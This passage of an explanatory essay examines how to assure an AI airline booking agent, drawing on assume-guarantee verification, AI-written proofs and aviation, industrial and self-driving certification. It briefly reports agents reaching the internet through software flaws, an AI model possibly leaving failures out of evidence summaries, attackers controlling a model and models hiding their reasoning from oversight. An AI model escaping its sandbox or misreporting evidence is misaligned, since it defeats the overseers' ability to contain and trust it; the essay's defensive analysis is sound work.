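*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing the problem. In assume-guarantee reasoning, each part of a system has a contract that guarantees a certain result if certain assumptions hold. Engineers can then check the parts separately, as long as each part's guarantee satisfies the next part's assumptions. In the paper's version, each guarantee holds only with some probability.

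In their example, a caregiver tells a robot in a care home to visit three rooms before 3 p.m., bring water if needed and not disturb anyone who is resting. The last column of the table applies the layers to the booking agent.

| Layer | Assumes | Promises | Booking agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | An authorised person made the request | The plan matches the request and breaks no policy or ethical rule | The agent has understood the customer and is offering something the policy allows |
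| Operational | The user layer kept its promise | The robot acts only in conditions for which someone has certified it | The records are up to date and the payment service is working |
| Functional | The operational layer kept its promise | The robot doesn't collide with anyone or use too much force, and stops safely if something goes wrong | Each tool call does what it should, and no refund exceeds the fare |

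If one of the rooms is closed for a clinical procedure, the operational layer blocks that visit. If a resident steps into the corridor, the functional layer makes the robot wait.

The chance that all three promises hold is the product of the layers' success rates, each measured on cases where the earlier layers succeeded. With illustrative rates of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96, the chance is about 0.857. If the company knows only how often each layer succeeds overall, say 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, it can guarantee only a chance of $0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 - 2 = 0.77$.

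The paper's other calculations contain mistakes. Its proposed tighter lower bound, which adds the chances of two layers failing together, is actually an upper bound because it overcounts the cases in which all three fail. In the paper's example, this bound is 0.830 and the exact value is 0.826. A second exact formula gives 0.857 for the same system, which can happen only because the example's figures contradict each other.

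Bensalem and colleagues also claim that strengthening other layers can't make up for a weak one. In their example, the operational layer falls from 0.90 to 0.75, and raising the other two to 0.99 doesn't restore the original bound of 0.77. But if the operational layer had fallen only to 0.85, the same improvement would have raised the bound to 0.83.

For the airline, the overall result can't be better than the weakest layer allows. If the agent understands 97% of customers correctly, at most 97% of cases can go right, even with a proof that refunds never exceed the fare. The user layer also depends most on a language model's interpretation, so it is the hardest to verify.

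The argument doesn't establish that three layers are "structurally required". It starts from requirements that already describe three stages: someone must certify the plan before the agent observes the world, the conditions once the agent has observed them, and the movements as they happen. Bensalem and colleagues also treat any single component that makes all the checks in sequence as a hidden version of their design, so it's hard to see what could count against the claim.

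The requirements also don't suit the booking agent well. It can't tell whether the policy allows a cancellation until it has looked up when the customer booked, so the check on the plan has to come after that lookup. The agent has no continuous movement to control, and a single monitor that reads the database just before each tool call could enforce the refund limit. The paper is right, though, that a check that runs before a fact is available can't guarantee anything that depends on that fact.

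### Proofs that AI writes and software checks

Supporters of formal verification have a good answer to the old complaint that proofs take too much work: language models can write them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that the job is ideal for these models because their mistakes do no harm. A small, trusted program rejects any invalid proof, and the model tries again. Kleppmann would prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code.

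Two projects in the autumn of 2026 support this. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports the length of the proofs, which is more than anyone could read. If the checker is sound, people don't need to read them.

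The libraries come from a Google project that looks for crashes by feeding programs huge numbers of unusual inputs. Such tests try only some of the possible inputs, while a proof covers them all. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 places where a test can start, for inputs under 64 megabytes and on a model of one type of processor running Linux. They show that the program exits without crashing, misusing memory or failing its own internal checks. This specification suits almost any program, which must have made it easier to verify so many, but a library can meet it and still return wrong answers.

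The other project required more specific properties. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) used Google DeepMind's agents to verify the software library behind Signal. The proofs show, for example, that the library has forward secrecy, which means that stealing today's keys doesn't expose earlier messages. The 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a description of how the processor behaves. That is 250 times less to review, but at 100 lines an hour it would still take one person more than six working weeks.

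Verified software can also withstand real attacks, as it did in an earlier US military programme cited by Ammann, where attackers made sustained attempts to break into systems that included a helicopter with people on board. For agents, the most immediate use of verification is on the software around the model, such as the monitor, the sandbox and the booking database. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through flaws in shared software. Proofs could rule out some kinds of flaw there, but not a permission that the designers granted by mistake.

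On the other side, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has moved to the specification and the model. In one case they discuss, the head of Anthropic's coding agent had Claude formalise the company's toolkit for building agents, which led to 16 sets of fixes. They accept that the bugs were real, but say that a run like this doesn't show the code is correct, because the AI also chose what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus work for a verification company, so they have an interest in saying that specifications need experts. But their argument is sound, because a checker can confirm that a proof matches its specification, but not that the specification is the right one.

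The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Kleppmann also expects the difficulty to move to specifications, and Ammann writes that trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". They still disagree about how much AI can help with specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that it could propose them, criticise them and find cases where two candidates give different results.

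That would help the airline with its rule on cancelled flights. An AI could describe a passenger whose outbound flight is cancelled but whose return flight is still running, and ask a manager whether the passenger may cancel the whole ticket. The manager's answer would settle the rule, and a monitor could enforce it exactly. The same method could produce hard cases about fairness, such as the customer whose mother has died. But managers may disagree about these cases, and their answers may not provide a rule that covers the next one.

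## Assurance arguments and certification in other industries

Aircraft, railway signals and self-driving cars all act without a person approving each step. Nobody has proved that these systems are safe as a whole, or tested them long enough to rule out rare disasters. Regulators let them operate because several kinds of evidence support each other, including evidence about how engineers built them, and because regulators can restrict where and how they run.

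An airline could apply the same approach to its booking agent. It would benefit less from other industries' numerical targets than from their practice of writing down the conditions a safety claim depends on and withdrawing the claim when those conditions change.

### One failure in a billion hours

The best-known target comes from civil aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sets stricter limits for more severe failures.

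| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

People often take the last row to mean that an aircraft may crash once in a billion hours. But the limit applies to each failure condition, such as losing all flight controls, and an aircraft has many of these. The figure goes back to British regulators' work on Concorde in the 1960s. They put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth came from faults in the aircraft's systems. They later divided that share equally among an assumed hundred catastrophic failure conditions:

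$$10^{-6} \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{100} = 10^{-9}.$$

A thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years will fly 90 million hours in total. If all hundred conditions were exactly at their limits, we should expect about nine catastrophic failures in that time. The FAA says the figures are not accident-rate goals.

Engineers calculate an aircraft's failure rate from the failure rates of parts that back each other up, rather than testing the aircraft for a billion hours. If two pumps fail independently, each at most three times in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is below one in a billion. By the rule of three, 100,000 failure-free hours are enough to support each pump's figure.

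The FAA doesn't accept such a calculation on its own. It also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, and it treats multiple failures as one unless the manufacturer can show they are independent. By that standard, two agents built on the same model would not count as backups for each other.

The calculation also leaves out the parts of aviation that most resemble a language model. The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to quantify mistakes by pilots or mechanics. For complex software, which nobody can test exhaustively, it accepts development assurance, a disciplined process of writing requirements, checking them and verifying the design against them. The process is stricter where a malfunction would do more harm, but it doesn't demonstrate that the software fails less than once in a billion hours.

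### The strictest industrial level

Factories, railways and chemical plants use IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a reactor when the pressure rises too high. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, sets out the standard's four safety integrity levels. At level 4, the strictest, a safety function needed less than once a year may fail between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of the times it is needed. For a function needed more often, the standard allows $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ dangerous failures per hour. Rabanser and colleagues give the level 4 requirement as a probability below $10^{-5}$, without saying whether this is per demand or per hour. Their figure is ten times stricter than the standard's limit per demand and a thousand times looser than its limit per hour.

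A level applies to a single safety function, so the airline could assign one to its refund limit but not to the booking agent as a whole. A refund monitor runs all day, so the hourly figures apply, and even level 1 allows only one dangerous failure every 11 to 114 years.

Some industries exclude level 4 because they find it unrealistic, while railway signalling often depends on it. Each level also has requirements for hardware, software development and working procedures, because the calculated failure rates leave out some kinds of failure. Independent firms usually certify the products, and plant owners then record failures in operation and recalculate the rates.

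### Miles driven and miles needed

Self-driving cars are a closer comparison, because they rely on learned models in surroundings that nobody can fully describe. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show they were safe. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Showing a lower rate with 95% confidence would take about 275 million miles without a death.

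Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had covered about 271 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction that implies about three crashes instead of 58. With so few crashes, random variation alone means the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere between about 85% and 99%. The record is much weaker evidence about deaths, since we would expect only about three in that distance at the rate Kalra and Paddock used for human drivers.

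Waymo reports an 82% reduction in all crashes with injuries. An independent study described in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. The studies must count different crashes, because Waymo's figures imply about 0.7 injury crashes per million miles. Both give strong evidence that the cars crash less than people on the roads where they operate.

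The early evidence was far weaker. Waymo (2023) counted two collisions of the kind people report to the police in its first million driverless miles. That count is consistent with a true rate as high as 6.3 per million miles, which is higher than the human rate in the later study, though the two studies may define collisions differently.

Companies and regulators dealt with this by releasing the cars in stages. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and carrying the public. The disengagement records that Pan and colleagues analysed come from testing with safety drivers, in which Waymo drove about 2.7 million miles over two years. The rate of disengagements is a convenient measure, but it can mislead. Cruise's rate fell by about 7% a month, while Waymo's showed no clear trend. Yet California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October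 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

A good average also doesn't show that a system is safe in every condition. Analysts caution that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). In November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones, California called the cars an "imminent hazard" and took them off freeways (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. An airline could similarly respond to a problem by withdrawing its agent's refund tool but still letting the agent look up reservations.

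Safety evidence for self-driving cars is possible because crashes are hard to miss, companies record mileage, and human drivers provide a benchmark. AI agents lack much of this. If an airline's agent wrongly cancels a ticket, the mistake may go unnoticed for weeks, and an airline that has never measured its own staff's error rate has nothing to compare the agent with.

### An assurance case for the booking agent

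An assurance case combines evidence into one argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides it into claims, which are true or false; evidence, which establishes facts; and arguments, which explain why the facts support the claims. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), the main claim should identify the system's versions, tools, tasks, operating conditions and authority, and the risk its owner accepts.

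For the booking agent, the main claim could be:

> Version 12 of the agent may cancel economy tickets and issue refunds without staff approval, for logged-in customers writing in English. No refund will exceed the fare, and at most one ordinary request in 1,000 will lead to a wrong cancellation.

"Version 12" stands for a particular model, prompt, policy and set of tools. The claim then rests on four sub-claims.

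| Sub-claim | Evidence | What voids it |
|---|---|---|
| No refund exceeds the fare | A proof about the refund monitor, and a check that nothing else can pay refunds | A new way to make payments, or wrong fares in the database |
| At most one ordinary request in 1,000 leads to a wrong cancellation | 3,000 independent test requests, sampled from real ones, with no wrong cancellation | A change to the model, prompt, policy or tools, or a new mix of requests |
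| A dishonest customer can affect only their own bookings | Tests of the login system and of each tool's permissions | A tool that accepts other customers' reservation numbers |
| Staff will notice if errors become common | A monthly audit of 2,000 randomly chosen requests | A missed audit, or six or more wrong cancellations in one audit |

The limit of six in the last row is a compromise between false alarms and missed problems. If the true rate of wrong cancellations is one in 1,000, an audit will find six or more only about 2% of the time, so false alarms are rare. If the rate rises to one in 200, the audit will find at least six about 93% of the time.

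Writing the case out also exposes its weak points. The refund proof and the cancellation tests both assume that the booking records are correct, so one database fault could undermine two sub-claims. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without considering such common causes. The third sub-claim stops a thief who has stolen one customer's password from reaching other customers' bookings, but doesn't protect that customer.

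Pan and colleagues recommend writing a case like this before giving a system more autonomy. They would at first limit the system to tasks that a person confirms, and would require a check before irreversible actions until the controls have worked in real use.

### When the evidence expires

The evidence in an assurance case stops being valid when the model, the prompt or the tools change. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) notes that traditional cases assume a fairly stable system, stable evidence and changes managed by people, and that agents challenge all three assumptions. It proposes that cases for agents track "invalidation events", which the last column of the table lists for the airline.

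If the airline switches to a new model, the 3,000 test requests no longer support the second sub-claim, but the proof about the refund monitor is still valid because it never depended on the model. The airline can practically repeat 3,000 tests for every new model, but promising at most one wrong cancellation in 100,000 would require 300,000. It therefore makes sense to prevent the worst outcomes with software outside the model and to rely on testing only for errors the airline can tolerate.

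The airline might not know that the model has changed. Lee and colleagues note that the companies behind these models can update them outside the system owner's control. The airline could insist on a fixed version in its contract or run a small set of tests every day, but a small set would reveal only large changes. An airline running 100 tests a day would still see no errors on more than a third of days if the error rate rose from one in 1,000 to one in 100.

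Self-driving cars raise the same difficulty, because Waymo's 271 million miles cover several years of software updates. The total is good evidence about how the company develops and releases software, but weaker evidence about its latest version.

Whole types of evidence can become less useful too. Reid and colleagues caution that some oversight methods depend on properties of current models that may not last. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which makes visible reasoning weaker evidence of what they are doing.

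### What agents' developers and users must do

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on standards for agents, but none of the work described here is binding. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is a draft method for designing tests of AI systems, including agents, around an organisation's own goals. Its comment period ended on 6 October. NIST also drafted voluntary guidance on benchmark tests of models and agents, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) supports voluntary guidelines, shared protocols and research on how to verify agents' identities.

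Developers such as Anthropic and Google publish risk reports under safety policies that they wrote and can change. These reports concentrate on extreme dangers, such as help with weapons, so they offer little support for a claim about refunds. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, goes further by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. But it defines these incidents mainly in terms of catastrophic risks. Courts may yet impose other duties through cases such as California's suit against OpenAI. The European Union's AI Act will require assessments for listed high-risk uses such as hiring, but the list doesn't include selling or cancelling airline tickets.

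Companies can also buy certification. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI and does not measure how often its agents fail. AIUC-1, a standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is aimed at agents and links audits and repeated testing to insurance. Because an insurer must pay for the losses its policy covers, it has a reason to find out how often the agent fails. Both standards are voluntary, although a customer can make either a condition of a contract.

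Incident reporting is more developed in transport than it is for AI agents. Waymo reports crashes to federal safety authorities, and California also required companies testing self-driving cars to report their mileage, so researchers could calculate crash rates. NASA has collected confidential reports of aviation errors and near misses since 1976, and the FAA generally doesn't penalise people for unintentional violations that they report promptly. Such reports can reveal hazards before anyone gets hurt. Pan and colleagues find that there is still no repository of agent failures in the field that also records exposure, software versions and permissions.

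### Why the comparison may fail

An aircraft's control system has a specified job, but developers discover many of a language model's abilities only after training it. Lee and colleagues argue that traditional safety cases are therefore not enough on their own. This is a good reason not to certify a general-purpose agent, but it matters less for a booking agent with a few tools, because the safety claim can be limited to that one use. For a coding agent that can write and run any program, a useful safety claim would have to be mostly about the isolated computer it runs on.

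Attackers are a harder problem. The FAA's definition of external events explicitly excludes sabotage, which aviation covers in separate security standards, so the one-in-a-billion target doesn't account for anyone trying to cause the failure. Because the airline can't estimate how often attackers will succeed, it has to assume in its assurance case that they sometimes control the model. It therefore has to limit what the model can reach, even though that makes the agent less useful.

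People can also write an assurance case to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The people who prepared its safety case had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that their work had suffered from a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

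The usual remedy is independent review, and Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited outsiders check each case. The Nimrod's safety case also had an independent adviser, so a reviewer's signature is not enough. Reviewers need time, access to the system and a reason to look for flaws. If the airline uses an AI model to select or summarise the evidence, they also need the original records, because the model may leave out important failures. The airline can make its own case harder to distort by deciding which conditions would void the case before seeing any results. If an audit then finds six wrong cancellations, the agent loses its permission to cancel tickets until staff have found the cause and repeated the tests.
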